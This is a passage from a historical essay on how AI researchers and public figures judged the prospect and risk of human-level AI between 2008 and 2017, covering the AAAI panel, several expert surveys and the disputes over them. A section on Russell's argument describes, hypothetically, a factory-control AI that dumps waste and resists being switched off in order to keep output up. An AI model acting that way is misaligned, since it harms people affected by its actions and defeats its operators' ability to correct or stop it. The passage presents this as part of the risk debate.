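Legg's recollections are more colourful, but they date from after his success with DeepMind, which he co-founded in 2010, and successful founders tend to remember fierce opposition. He told TIME in 2023 that he used to raise AGI with job applicants to see how they reacted, because "a lot of people found that sort of thing completely bonkers". He also said that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two leading researchers on neural networks, had thought him "pretty crazy" for giving human-level AI a 50% chance by 2028. Legg had given that forecast in a published interview in 2011. The host of the 2025 interview attributed the phrase "lunatic fringe" to Legg, as a description of how people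 used to see the subject.

Yudkowsky's institute was in a harder position, since it warned of dangers from machines that most researchers did not expect to see. In 2013, by then renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, it was still trying to establish "Friendly AI", the study of how to keep self-improving machines beneficial to humanity, as an academic subject. Goertzel told Muehlhauser, who was running the institute, that the name was unlikely to catch on with academics, companies or journalists. He also asked whether any researchers were secretly interested in the topic, as they had been in AGI, and thought that establishing it would be harder if none were. Even people who took superintelligence seriously disagreed about how to make it safe. In 2009, Legg argued against relying on a single, centrally coordinated project, which he took to be the institute's plan, and preferred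 to fund several promising teams.

### The AAAI panel

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main professional body, took up the subject in 2008. Its president, Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz, commissioned a Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI asked the panel to consider what AI might achieve and when, including machines that surpassed human intelligence, and to respond to fears that people would lose control of them.

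The panel's 25 members all came from mainstream AI or close to it, and Goertzel, Legg, Hutter and Yudkowsky were not among them. Nineteen members met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast: Horvitz, Selman, Margaret Boden, Craig Boutilier, Greg Cooper, Tom Dean, Thomas Dietterich, David McAllester, Sheila McIlraith, Tom Mitchell, Andrew Ng, David Parkes, Edwina Rissland, Diana Spears, Milind Tambe, Sebastian Thrun, Manuela Veloso, David Waltz and Michael Wellman. The six who did not attend were Oren Etzioni, Barbara Grosz, Toru Ishida, Sarit Kraus, Alan Mackworth and Peter Stone.

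Biologists had met at Asilomar in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing genes from one organism into another. In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, an interim report dated August, Horvitz and Selman (2009) acknowledged that they had chosen the site partly for its symbolism, but thought the two situations were very different. The biologists had faced a sudden advance and halted some experiments, while AI had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress" at a pace its researchers openly called somewhat disappointing.

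McAllester, of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, led the subgroup on the pace of AI, public concerns and control. The subgroup reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion and attempts to write rules of behaviour for autonomous systems. According to Horvitz and Selman, the panel was sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and large-scale loss of control. The subgroup proposed telling people outside the field about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes", explaining why scientists felt comfortable, and returning attention to nearer-term problems.

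Despite their scepticism, the panellists wanted some research on control. They broadly agreed on the value of methods for "understanding and verifying the range of behaviors of complex computational systems", which would reduce unexpected outcomes. Verifying a system means establishing in advance, by proof or systematic checking, what it can and cannot do, so this was a mild version of the advice Wiener had given in 1960. Some panellists also wanted a sharper definition of the intelligence explosion, so that researchers could work out how likely its different forms were.

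Tambe's subgroup, which covered the shorter term, recommended work on protecting privacy, smooth handovers between automated systems and people, and machines that can explain their reasoning and their uncertainty. Its members also discussed how criminals or hostile governments might build malicious software that gathered information about its victims over a long period and then acted against them in secret. Horvitz and Selman knew of no such case, but the panel wanted defences before one occurred. Waltz's subgroup considered who should be liable when an autonomous system makes a serious mistake, whether in medicine or in aiming a weapon, and what happens when machines display feelings they do not have.

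AAAI lists Tambe's subgroup under the title "Potentially Disruptive Advances: Nature and Timing", but Horvitz and Selman gave no date or probability for human-level AI.

### The headline and the objections

Panel members began describing the meeting to outsiders in July 2009, before the interim report came out. Their accounts led to The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), which opened with computer scientists "impressed and alarmed" by advances in AI and debating limits on research. A photograph of a robot plugging itself in was captioned "Servant now, master later?" Two days later, New Scientist published "Smart machines: What's the worst that could happen?" AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists both articles in its coverage of the meeting.

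Below the headline, the article reported that the scientists generally discounted the idea of a centralised superintelligence and thought HAL, the murderous computer in the film *2001*, a long way off. They worried instead about criminals using speech software that could pass for a person, about robots that kill on their own, and about jobs. Mitchell, of Carnegie Mellon University, told the paper that he had gone to Asilomar optimistic about AI and convinced that the futurists' predictions were far off. He left wanting to speak out about how much personal data computers were collecting.

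The journalist's dramatic account had some basis, though. Horvitz suggested that some research might belong in a high-security laboratory, and the organisers had invited a comparison with dangerous biology by choosing Asilomar. Another of Horvitz's remarks shows how the singularity's followers looked to people inside the profession. He said that technologists were replacing religion, and he likened their ideas to the Rapture, when some Christians expect God to take believers up to heaven.

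Lance Fortnow, a computer scientist who knew several of the panellists, wrote in *The Singularity* (2009) that the Times article read a bit like bad science fiction. But he had also talked to McAllester, who thought the singularity would definitely happen and might come within a couple of decades. McAllester expected that people would first be able to converse easily with computers, and would notice this when automated help systems became genuinely helpful. Later a computer would improve itself, and the improved version would do the same. McAllester, who led the subgroup on control, thus did not share the "overall" scepticism that Horvitz and Selman had attributed to the panel without counting the dissenters. Fortnow disagreed with McAllester because he believed that people think in ways no computer ever can, a reason that does not appear in the panel's report. Several readers asked him to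 state this more precisely.

Other critics complained, fairly, that Horvitz and Selman had not justified their reassurance. The two men proposed telling the public why scientists were comfortable but did not give the reasons. They came closest with the remark about slow progress, which bears on when human-level AI might arrive but hardly at all on whether people could control it. Their report was short and interim, so it could leave arguments for later, but no final version had appeared by 2012, when a collection of essays on the singularity reprinted *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* with two replies.

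Itamar Arel, an engineer who worked on machine learning, replied that the panel's tone reflected the field's disappointment at having had no breakthrough, and warned that one might well come fairly soon. Simply dismissing the possibility, he said, could be "a historical mistake of epic proportions". He named deep machine learning, which passes data through many layers of processing, as an example of promising work inspired by the brain. The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge, who had popularised the idea of the singularity, was more at ease. He agreed with the panel that better collaboration between people and machines was important, and thought nobody needed to "cry in the wilderness" because more people would join the effort in time, mostly for happy reasons. Selman later described a marked change of mood among researchers.

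### Asking the enthusiasts

The best count of opinion near the mainstream came from AI@50, a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College marking the field's fiftieth anniversary. The audience included the surviving participants of the 1956 meeting that gave AI its name, along with graduate students on military research grants, and they voted with wireless handsets. Müller and Bostrom later obtained the unpublished results. When asked the earliest that machines could simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence, 50 of 123 people chose more than 50 years, another 50 chose never, and only 23 expected it within 50 years. The question set a very high bar, because a machine could do most human work without simulating every aspect of a mind.

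*How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reported much earlier dates from 21 people at the 2009 AGI conference, 17 of whom were doing AI research. Respondents filled in paper forms under their own names. Their median dates for a 50% chance were 2030 for a machine that could pass a third-grade school exam, 2040 for one that could pass as human in conversation (the Turing test) and 2045 for one that could do research worthy of a Nobel Prize. Some thought Nobel-level research would be easier than passing the Turing test, because a machine posing as a person also has to fake human irrationality. Respondents disagreed widely about the danger. Four put the chance of a bad outcome for humanity above 60%, regardless of whether an open-source project, the American military or a private company built the first machine to pass the Turing test.

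*How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010), a magazine summary of a survey, concluded that it was no longer a fringe belief that AGI was "just around the corner". The survey cannot support that conclusion, because it covered only 21 people at a conference for those trying to build AGI. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* notes that such people are probably highly selected for optimism. Goertzel and colleagues also claimed that their findings broadly agreed with those from AI@50, but four in five voters there had chosen more than 50 years or never.

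Sandberg and Bostrom, of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied large risks to civilisation, put similar questions to attendees at a conference on machine intelligence in Oxford in January 2011. They asked when machines could substitute for people in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports 35 replies, about 41% of those present. The median dates were 2028 for a 10% chance, 2050 for 50% and 2150 for 90%. Many respondents gave high probabilities to both extremely good and extremely bad results, so the split between the two in the totals did not come from disagreement between optimists and pessimists.

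The Oxford form also included a question about whether IBM's computer Watson would beat two human champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!* a month later. The median respondent gave Watson a 64.5% chance of winning, and it won. One quiz proves little about forecasting skill, but these respondents at least did not overrate the machine. Sandberg and Bostrom called their survey an informal poll of an "already self-selected group" and advised readers to take it with a large grain of salt.

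### What "one in three" conceals

Müller and Bostrom ran the last poll of the period, and the largest of experts, from November 2012 to May 2013. They defined HLMI by the ability to do most human jobs. Two of the four groups they polled already held strong views. Many people from the philosophy and theory conference in Thessaloniki criticized claims that progress would be easy, while those from the AGI conferences in Oxford wanted the field to return to general intelligence. The fifth column gives the median estimate of the chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of HLMI, and the last gives the average estimate of the probability of a bad or extremely bad outcome for humanity.

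| Group | Answers | Response rate | Even chance of HLMI (median) | Superintelligence within 30 years | Bad or extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory conference | 43 of 88 | 49% | 2048 | 60% | 35% |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 65% | 2040 | 90% | 36% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 10% | 2050 | 55% | 19% |
| Most-cited authors | 29 of 100 | 29% | 2050 | 50% | 21% |
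| All | 170 of 549 | 31% | 2040 | 75% | 31% |

(Müller and Bostrom counted anyone who belonged to two groups in both, so slightly fewer than 170 people may have answered.)

Müller and Bostrom summarised the bottom right-hand figure as a chance of "about one in three", and many readers took this to be the view of AI experts in general. But the two groups of established AI researchers put the risk at about one in five, while the two conference groups put it a little above one in three. The total was close to the conference groups' figure because they supplied 115 of the 170 answers.

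A rough correction is to weight each group by the number of people invited, on the assumption that those who stayed silent agreed with those in their group who replied:

(88 × 35% + 111 × 36% + 250 × 19% + 100 × 21%) ÷ 549 ≈ 25%

This lowers the answer to one in four. But it also counts 26 Greek researchers as 250, and nothing about the field made 250 the right number of Greek association members to invite. It is fairer to report the groups separately.

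The AGI attendees and the most-cited authors disagreed less about when HLMI would arrive than about how much it would change. Their median dates for a 50% chance of HLMI were ten years apart, but their mean dates were almost the same, at 2073 and 2072. The AGI attendees gave a total of 52% to the two extreme outcomes, with 28% for extremely good and 24% for existential catastrophe. The most-cited authors gave the two extremes only 28% and put the most weight, 40%, on "on balance good". They seem to have pictured a useful technology with some drawbacks. Etzioni, a member of the AAAI panel, later objected to using this poll as evidence of what experts think.

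Weighting cannot correct for who chose to reply within each group. Müller and Bostrom told everyone they invited that the results would appear in Bostrom's forthcoming book on superintelligence, which might have put sceptics off. Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI since 1965, refused to take part, calling the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". Some strong sceptics did reply. About 18% of respondents ticked a box stating that no method would ever contribute to HLMI, but only 4% answered "never" when asked for the year by which it had an even chance of arriving, so some of them contradicted themselves.

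To find out what the majority who had not answered thought, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 of them, 17 from the most-cited list, and urged each by personal email to respond. Three did. The two from the most-cited list expected high-level machine intelligence earlier than their group's median, and the third, from the Thessaloniki conference, expected it later. Müller and Bostrom found no sign that those who had not answered were more sceptical, but conceded that three replies were too few to judge.

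## Researchers divide over the risk, 2014 to 2017

Bart Selman, who had co-chaired the AAAI panel of 2008–09, recalled in *Intelligence Explosion*, the slides for a talk, that the panel had wanted careful study but saw no great urgency. Warnings came from outside the field then, and the panellists found them alarmist. Five years later, he thought, "a good fraction" of AI researchers felt differently because progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically.

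His main explanation was that machine perception had begun to work. Researchers had spent decades writing programs that planned, searched and reasoned, but these programs needed information about their surroundings that no system could reliably provide. Even Stanley, Sebastian Thrun's driverless car of 2005, drove "blind", as Selman put it. Once machines could recognise objects and speech, engineers could feed the results into existing planning and reasoning methods, which made those methods more useful.

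The improvement came from deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers on large collections of examples. Its core ideas dated from the mid-1980s, but they needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data, and many researchers had given up on them. Selman said that the field had not predicted deep learning's success, though Itamar Arel had come close to predicting it when he singled out the method as promising in his reply to the panel. Meanwhile, Google, Facebook and the Chinese search company Baidu were investing in AI on an unprecedented scale.

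Selman did not count how many people had changed their minds, and he did not think human-level AI was certain. Programs still lacked common sense. A person who reads that a ball crashed through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam" knows that "it" means the table, but programs had difficulty interpreting such sentences. Researchers also had no agreed plan. The biologists of 1975 had faced immediate dangers in their own laboratories and could contain or stop particular experiments. Selman thought AI researchers might agree to ban drones that kill on their own, but could hardly ban face recognition, which already existed, or the autonomy that driverless cars need. He preferred to build in safeguards, such as provable limits on what a system could do or a second program to monitor the first.

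### Warnings from famous people

In May 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, and the MIT physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek wrote a newspaper article about the film *Transcendence*. In *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) said that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction might be "our worst mistake in history". They argued that people would prepare if aliens announced they would arrive in a few decades, but were doing little to prepare for AI. They wrote that the effects of AI would depend in the short term on who controlled it, and in the long term on whether anyone could.

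The four complained that hardly anyone studied the problem outside a few non-profit institutes. Those they named included the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark had just helped found. Russell had co-written the standard AI textbook, but the headline named only Hawking, so many readers probably took the warning as a physicist's opinion about a field outside his own.

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out that summer and became a bestseller. Bostrom argued that a machine far more capable than people might pursue a badly chosen goal with disastrous results, and that people might get no chance to correct it. He compared humanity before an intelligence explosion to "small children playing with a bomb", but wrote that his argument did not depend on a breakthrough being near.

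Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, tweeted in August 2014 that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Answering a question at MIT on 24 October, he guessed that AI was probably humanity's "biggest existential threat", according to Live Science's report *Elon Musk* (2014). Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk* quoted him as saying at the same event that "we are summoning the demon". He likened AI's developers to the man in the story who is sure that his pentagram and holy water will control the demon.

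Hawking repeated the warning in December, when a BBC interviewer asked about the new software that helped him write and speak. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* quoted him as saying that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". He expected it to redesign itself ever faster, while slow biological evolution held people back. The BBC also quoted Rollo Carpenter, the creator of the chat program Cleverbot, who was more optimistic. Carpenter expected full AI within a few decades and thought it would probably do good, but said nobody could know whether it would help people, sideline them or "conceivably" destroy them.

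Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, joined the debate on 28 January 2015 in a question-and-answer session on Reddit. Someone asked him how much of an existential threat superintelligence would be, according to Cosmos' *Bill Gates concerned about artificial intelligence*. Gates expected machines to do many jobs first without being superintelligent, and to become intelligent enough to be a concern "a few decades after that". He could not understand why some people were unconcerned. But he had said a week earlier that he did not want to stop AI or slow it down, according to Engadget's *Bill Gates doesn't get why we're not worried about super intelligent AI* (2015).

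Hawking, Musk and Gates were not AI researchers, and their warnings were not entirely independent of one another. Scientific American reported that all three were responding to Tegmark's initiative. That is plausible for Hawking, who had written with Tegmark, and for Musk, who soon gave money to the institute. The evidence is weaker for Gates, who was answering a stranger's question.

Some defenders of the warnings appealed to expert opinion instead. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) cited a survey of the world's most-cited living AI scientists, who strongly expected a machine able to do most human jobs (HLMI) this century. Müller and Bostrom ran the survey, and only 29 of the 100 most-cited authors answered it.

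### Puerto Rico and the second Asilomar

From 2 to 5 January 2015, the Future of Life Institute held a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, for people who built AI and specialists in economics, law and ethics. According to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the organisers excluded journalists and barred anyone from sharing another person's remarks without permission, to encourage frank discussion. *Slides online from The Future of AI* (2015), a post on the forum LessWrong, listed Musk, Margaret Boden, Thomas Dietterich and DeepMind's three founders among the attendees. Boden and Dietterich had attended the AAAI panel's meeting in 2009, so the new meeting brought together mainstream researchers and people the earlier organisers had left out.

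The conference produced an open letter in favour of research to make AI "robust and beneficial", with a list of research priorities. The letter said that AI systems must do what people want them to do, and did not mention human extinction. A researcher who wanted reliable software could sign it even if they found Musk's talk of a demon ridiculous. Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory and disliked talk of machine uprisings, signed it.

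Those signatures are therefore weak evidence of agreement about existential risk. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021), a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, cites open letters with thousands of signatories to show a broad consensus on dealing with existing and future risks from AI. The letters support that general claim, but he also writes of a "scientific consensus" that sceptics of superintelligent AI reject.

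Soon after the meeting, Musk gave $10 million for research, $1.5 million of which went towards a centre under Bostrom. He also helped to found OpenAI that December. In January 2017 the institute held a second conference, at Asilomar, where the AAAI panel had met in 2009. *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, describes it as the sequel to the Puerto Rico meeting. All three of the Cambridge centre's founders spoke or sat on panels at Asilomar.

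The participants adopted 23 principles. Many covered matters few people would dispute, such as privacy and the sharing of benefits, but others went well beyond the 2015 letter. In these, the participants advised against strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI's capabilities, since researchers did not agree on how capable it could become. They also called for planning against catastrophic and existential risks in proportion to the expected harm, and for developers to cooperate so that they would not cut corners on safety in a race. Eight years earlier, the AAAI panel had wanted to reassure the public about "radical outcomes". However, the principles were not binding, and the people who accepted an invitation to a conference on beneficial AI were not a representative sample of the field.

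### The sceptics' case

Andrew Ng, who had also attended the 2009 meeting, became the best-known sceptic through a comparison he made in February 2015. Ng, who had built AI systems at Google and was by then Baidu's chief scientist, told a reporter that he saw no more point in trying to stop AI from turning evil than in "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". Later quotations usually left out the rest of his argument, which appears in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. Ng granted that people might one day colonise Mars, that it might become crowded and polluted, and that many might die, but he said nobody could do anything productive about it now. He thought evil machines might likewise be hundreds or thousands of years away, and he did not know how to work usefully on something so distant.

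Ng claimed that the danger was remote and that early work on it would be wasted. His evidence for the first claim came from machine translation. Programs had processed nearly all the parallel Chinese and English text in the world, far more than any person could read in a lifetime, and still translated far worse than people who had read a fraction of it. Ng concluded that people learn very differently and that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. This was good evidence that existing algorithms lacked something, but not of how long it would take to find.

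By March 2016 the comparison had become shorter. Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, quoted Ng as saying that "worrying about killer robots today" was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. This version no longer explained why work on the problem would be unproductive. In both interviews Ng still expected AI to do harm by taking people's jobs, and in the first he feared that it would do so much faster than industrialisation had displaced farm workers.

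LeCun was less dismissive of the risk than his reputation suggested. He called the singularity so distant that people could write science fiction about it, but said that even a very unlikely and very distant AI uprising deserved thought, precautions and guidelines, just as bioethics panels had considered genetic engineering before it was widely used. "We have quite a bit of time," he added. He worried more about exaggeration, and had written in 2013 that hype had "killed AI four times in the last five decades". On this view, warnings about superintelligence could do the same damage as inflated sales claims, because both led people to expect machines that nobody knew how to build.

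Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, argued that people confused intelligence with autonomy, and that a program could be very good at a task without wanting anything or acting on its own. He also thought alarm distracted people from the benefits of AI. He told Inverse that preventable medical error was the third-leading cause of death in American hospitals, and he looked forward to programs that would use the research to help doctors avoid such mistakes.

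The closest thing to an official statement of this outlook came in September 2016 from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a long-running Stanford University project that Eric Horvitz had started. A panel led by Peter Stone looked ahead to 2030 and found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind. No machine had lasting goals and intentions of its own, and the panel did not expect anyone to build one in the near future. Three of its members, Stone, Etzioni and Sarit Kraus, had also served on the AAAI panel. Their conclusion did not contradict Bostrom, who had not called the danger imminent either, but it did contradict newspaper coverage that presented it that way.

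Some sceptics were less polite, and Yampolskiy collected phrases such as "nerd Apocalypse", "AI weenies" and "Terminator-like fantasies" from their writings. He in turn calls the more extreme sceptics "deniers" and compares them with people who deny climate change. He also points out that AI researchers' salaries and reputations depend on the field's freedom to continue. That is a fair reason to be cautious about their reassurances, but an institute that studies existential risk has a similar interest in finding such risks.

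### Why a distant risk might need work now

Like many sceptics, Russell thought superintelligence was probably more than 25 years away, and he did not expect machines to become conscious and turn on their makers. He worried that they would do exactly what people had told them to do. Nobody knows how to write down everything people care about, so a machine's objective may leave something out. A sufficiently capable machine will also try to keep running and to acquire resources, because it can't complete its task otherwise. If the objective covers only some of the things the machine can change, the machine will often push the others to extremes.

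Suppose a factory's owners tell a control program to maximise output but don't mention waste. The program controls the machines' speed and how much waste goes into the river. If treating the waste uses electricity that could run the machines, the plan with the highest output is to treat none of it. A weak program might never find this plan, but a stronger one would. The stronger program might also find that the owners intended to switch the factory off. It would need no malice or wishes of its own to resist them, because a shutdown would reduce output to nothing.

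This partly answers Etzioni, because Russell's machine only pursues a goal that someone gave it. But the machine must be able to act in the world, plan ahead and anticipate its operators, and Etzioni could reply that engineers need not build such a machine. Many LessWrong readers shared Bostrom's fears, but a commenter in the site's discussion *Etzioni: AI will empower us, not exterminate us* conceded that the link between general intelligence and autonomy "would have to be shown with a lot more rigor".

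Russell liked to answer confident predictions that AI was centuries away with a story about nuclear physics. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the world's leading nuclear physicist, dismissed the extraction of energy from atoms as "moonshine". Less than 24 hours later Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that an eminent expert can be wrong about what is possible, though one case cannot establish how often this happens. In AI, experts had mostly made the opposite mistake, promising machines that did not arrive.

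The argument for starting early depends more on how long the safety work takes. If human-level AI is 50 years away, researchers can wait 20 years if they need 30 to learn how to control it, but they are already late if they need 60. Nobody knew either number, and Ng could still object that work on unknown machines would be useless whenever it began. Selman and Russell thought some of the work could start at once, such as proving limits to a program's behaviour. The speed of progress also mattered, because engineers could study each new danger as it appeared if machines improved gradually, but an intelligence explosion might leave them no time.

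In *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a widely read blog post, Alexander (2015) argued that the two sides hardly disagreed, because both sceptics and believers thought that a few bright people should begin preliminary work but that nobody should panic or ban research. To counter articles that set celebrities against "real" researchers, Alexander listed respected figures who took superintelligence seriously. They included Russell, David McAllester, Shane Legg and Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the most widely used textbook on reinforcement learning (training by reward).

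Alexander's list proved that such researchers existed, but it mixed people who feared superintelligence with people who expected it without fearing it. Hans Moravec, for example, welcomed intelligent robots as humanity's heirs. The supposed agreement also fits LeCun and Horvitz better than Ng. Horvitz doubted that his virtual receptionist could lead to a machine that took over the world, but he thought the stakes were high enough to justify some effort even if the chance was small. Ng thought such effort would be unproductive.

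Alexander quoted Russell as saying that senior people who had never shown any concern in public were "privately thinking" that the field should take the issue very seriously, a claim outsiders could not check. At least one junior researcher published his doubts. In *Truth in the 'Killer Robots' Angle?*, Rahtz (2017) wrote that he had entered the field unequivocally excited and had not expected "such a persistent sense of unease".

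### The quarrel over one question

In March 2016 Etzioni had AAAI send an anonymous, one-question survey to 193 of its fellows, whom the association elects for significant work in the field, usually over at least ten years. He gave them Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when they thought "we will achieve" it. Eighty fellows (41%) replied, according to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*.

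| Answer | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Geoffrey Hinton, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and Peter Norvig of Google were among those who answered. In September Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He treated 25 years as the limit of what anyone could foresee, added the last two rows together, and concluded that 92.5% of the fellows placed superintelligence beyond that limit.

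He also printed some of their comments, and BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence* reproduces several of them. One fellow expected superintelligence to take centuries, "but not never". Another wrote that single-purpose programs could sometimes beat people, but that the world is not neatly divided into single-question problems. A third called Bostrom "a professional scare monger" and the "Donald Trump" of AI.

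Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in the poll but was still worried, and he objected to Etzioni's use of his answer. *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, which he wrote with Dafoe for the same magazine, replied that Etzioni had asked only about timing, not about a threat to humanity. Etzioni had then assumed that nobody worries about things more than 25 years away. Bostrom thought that the experts in his own survey had put too little probability on late dates. Dafoe and Russell wrote that, by Etzioni's reasoning, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change.

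They pointed out that Müller and Bostrom had in fact asked about danger. More than half of the most-cited authors who answered that survey gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. They found the two surveys entirely consistent on timing. They also suggested that Etzioni's headline could just as easily have been that 75% of experts thought superintelligence inevitable.

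On 2 November Etzioni apologised for printing the comparison with Trump and wrote that he had also apologised to Bostrom, who had accepted. He agreed that scientists should judge statements about the risk by data and that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He wrote that "time will tell" on the other points, but did not explain why a question about dates should count as evidence about danger.

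Dafoe and Russell were right on that main point. The poll can't show that experts saw no threat, because a fellow who expected superintelligence to destroy humanity in 2050 and one who expected it to cure cancer in 2050 would have ticked the same box. The poll isn't very informative about dates either. Etzioni wanted a single best guess, so a fellow who gave superintelligence a 30% chance of arriving within 25 years would still choose "more than 25 years". If all 54 fellows in that row gave it a 30% chance, and the six in the row above gave it 60%, the average across the 80 fellows would be about 25%. If the 54 gave it only 2%, the average would be about 6%, but Etzioni's table would be exactly the same.

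Dafoe and Russell also overstated some things. Expecting superintelligence does not necessarily mean thinking it inevitable. Their "more than half" of the most-cited authors was more than half of 29 people, and their 15% included results that were bad "on balance" as well as catastrophes. Dafoe was also a research associate at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, which the note about him under the article did not mention.

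Of the 193 fellows polled, all distinguished researchers, 80 replied. None of them thought superintelligence was most likely to arrive within ten years, and a quarter thought it would never arrive. This was useful evidence against anyone who claimed that experts thought superintelligence was imminent, though Bostrom had not claimed that.

### What machine-learning authors thought in 2016

In May and June 2016, before the fellows' answers were published, Grace and colleagues ran the first AI Impacts survey. They contacted all 1,634 researchers who had published papers at the 2015 NIPS and ICML conferences, two of the leading venues in machine learning, and 352 (21%) replied. On average, those who did not reply had spent longer in the field (11.1 years, against 8.6 for those who did) and had more citations. These differences probably had little effect on the forecast dates, because Grace and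 colleagues found that neither seniority nor citations predicted a respondent's forecast.

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) meant that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were to ignore jobs for which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider what would be feasible rather than what people would adopt. Their aggregate forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance within nine years and a 50% chance within 45 years, by 2061. It gave the full automation of every occupation a 50% chance within 122 years, by 2138.

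The gap was even larger in some of the raw answers. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reports that the median respondent gave HLMI a 10% chance within 20 years and full automation a 0.01% chance. The second group had first thought about particular jobs, including truck driver, surgeon and AI researcher, and then about the job they expected machines to take over last. Picturing that job may have made them less willing to say that machines would soon do every job. Whatever the cause, the 2061 forecast did not reflect a settled opinion.

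Where respondents had studied mattered almost as much as how the question was worded. Those with undergraduate degrees from Asia gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 30 years, while those with undergraduate degrees from North America gave the same chance within 74 years. Dafoe and Russell's dispute with Etzioni had involved mostly Western scientists, and neither side considered that experts in Asia and North America might hold different views.

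These researchers gave machines at least an even chance of mastering 20 of 32 specific tasks within ten years. They thought machines were about ten years from writing high-school history essays but 43 years from producing original mathematics good enough for the top journals.

Assuming that HLMI would eventually exist, the median respondent gave a 20% chance of an extremely good long-run outcome and a 5% chance of an extremely bad one, "e.g. human extinction". The median chance that machines would become vastly better than people at every profession within two years of HLMI was 10%.

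Grace and colleagues also showed respondents Russell's argument about badly specified objectives. Seventy per cent thought it described at least a moderately important problem, although only 5% placed the problem among the most important in the field. Sixty-three per cent considered working on it now less valuable than working on other problems in AI, and only 8% considered it more valuable. AI Impacts described the results as broad support for "the premises and conclusions" of the case for AI safety. The premises had support, but the case also included starting work early, and on this most respondents were closer to Ng than to Russell.

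Of the respondents, 48% wanted society to give more priority to research on reducing AI's risks, and 12% wanted less. The definition of this research included making programs easier to interpret and studying how the public could benefit from AI, so a researcher could favour more of it without worrying about extinction.

The survey also included a question about what people with concerns about AI misunderstood. Of the 74 researchers who described a misunderstanding, 13 said people underestimated how far away AGI was at the current rate of progress, and 11 said people wrongly expected AI to control or fight humanity. Only two thought people overestimated the distance to strong AI.

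### Walsh's experts and readers

In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, tested whether non-experts expected HLMI sooner than experts did. In January and February 2017 he surveyed 200 authors from two AI conferences, 101 robotics experts and 548 readers of *The Conversation*, a website where academics write for the public. He used Müller and Bostrom's looser definition of HLMI, a computer that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. He also asked respondents which of 70 occupations machines were likely to threaten within two decades.

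| Group | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% chance | 90% chance | Occupations at risk, of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 | 31.1 |
| Robotics experts | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 | 29.0 |
| Readers | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 | 36.5 |

(The dates are medians and the numbers of occupations are means. Only 473 readers completed the questions on occupations.)

The readers expected an even chance of HLMI more than 20 years earlier than the experts did. Respondents who expected it sooner also tended to think that more jobs were at risk. But at least 85% of the readers had a degree and 40% reported an income of $100,000 or more, so they were not a cross-section of the public. They found the questionnaire at the end of an article about a program that had just beaten some of the world's best poker players. The article also discussed a study of the jobs that machines might take, and both topics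 may have led the readers to give earlier dates. Walsh gives no response rate for the experts, and he collected replies from the roboticists until he had at least 100.

Grace and colleagues were encouraged that their median date for a 50% chance of HLMI, before any averaging of curves, was 2057, close to the 2061 and 2065 given by Walsh's experts. They concluded that opinion on HLMI was much the same across the field. They described the two surveys' questions as almost identical, but their own definition of HLMI was far stricter and should have produced a later date, not a slightly earlier one. The machine-learning researchers they surveyed may have been more optimistic than Walsh's experts, or both groups may not have read the definition closely.

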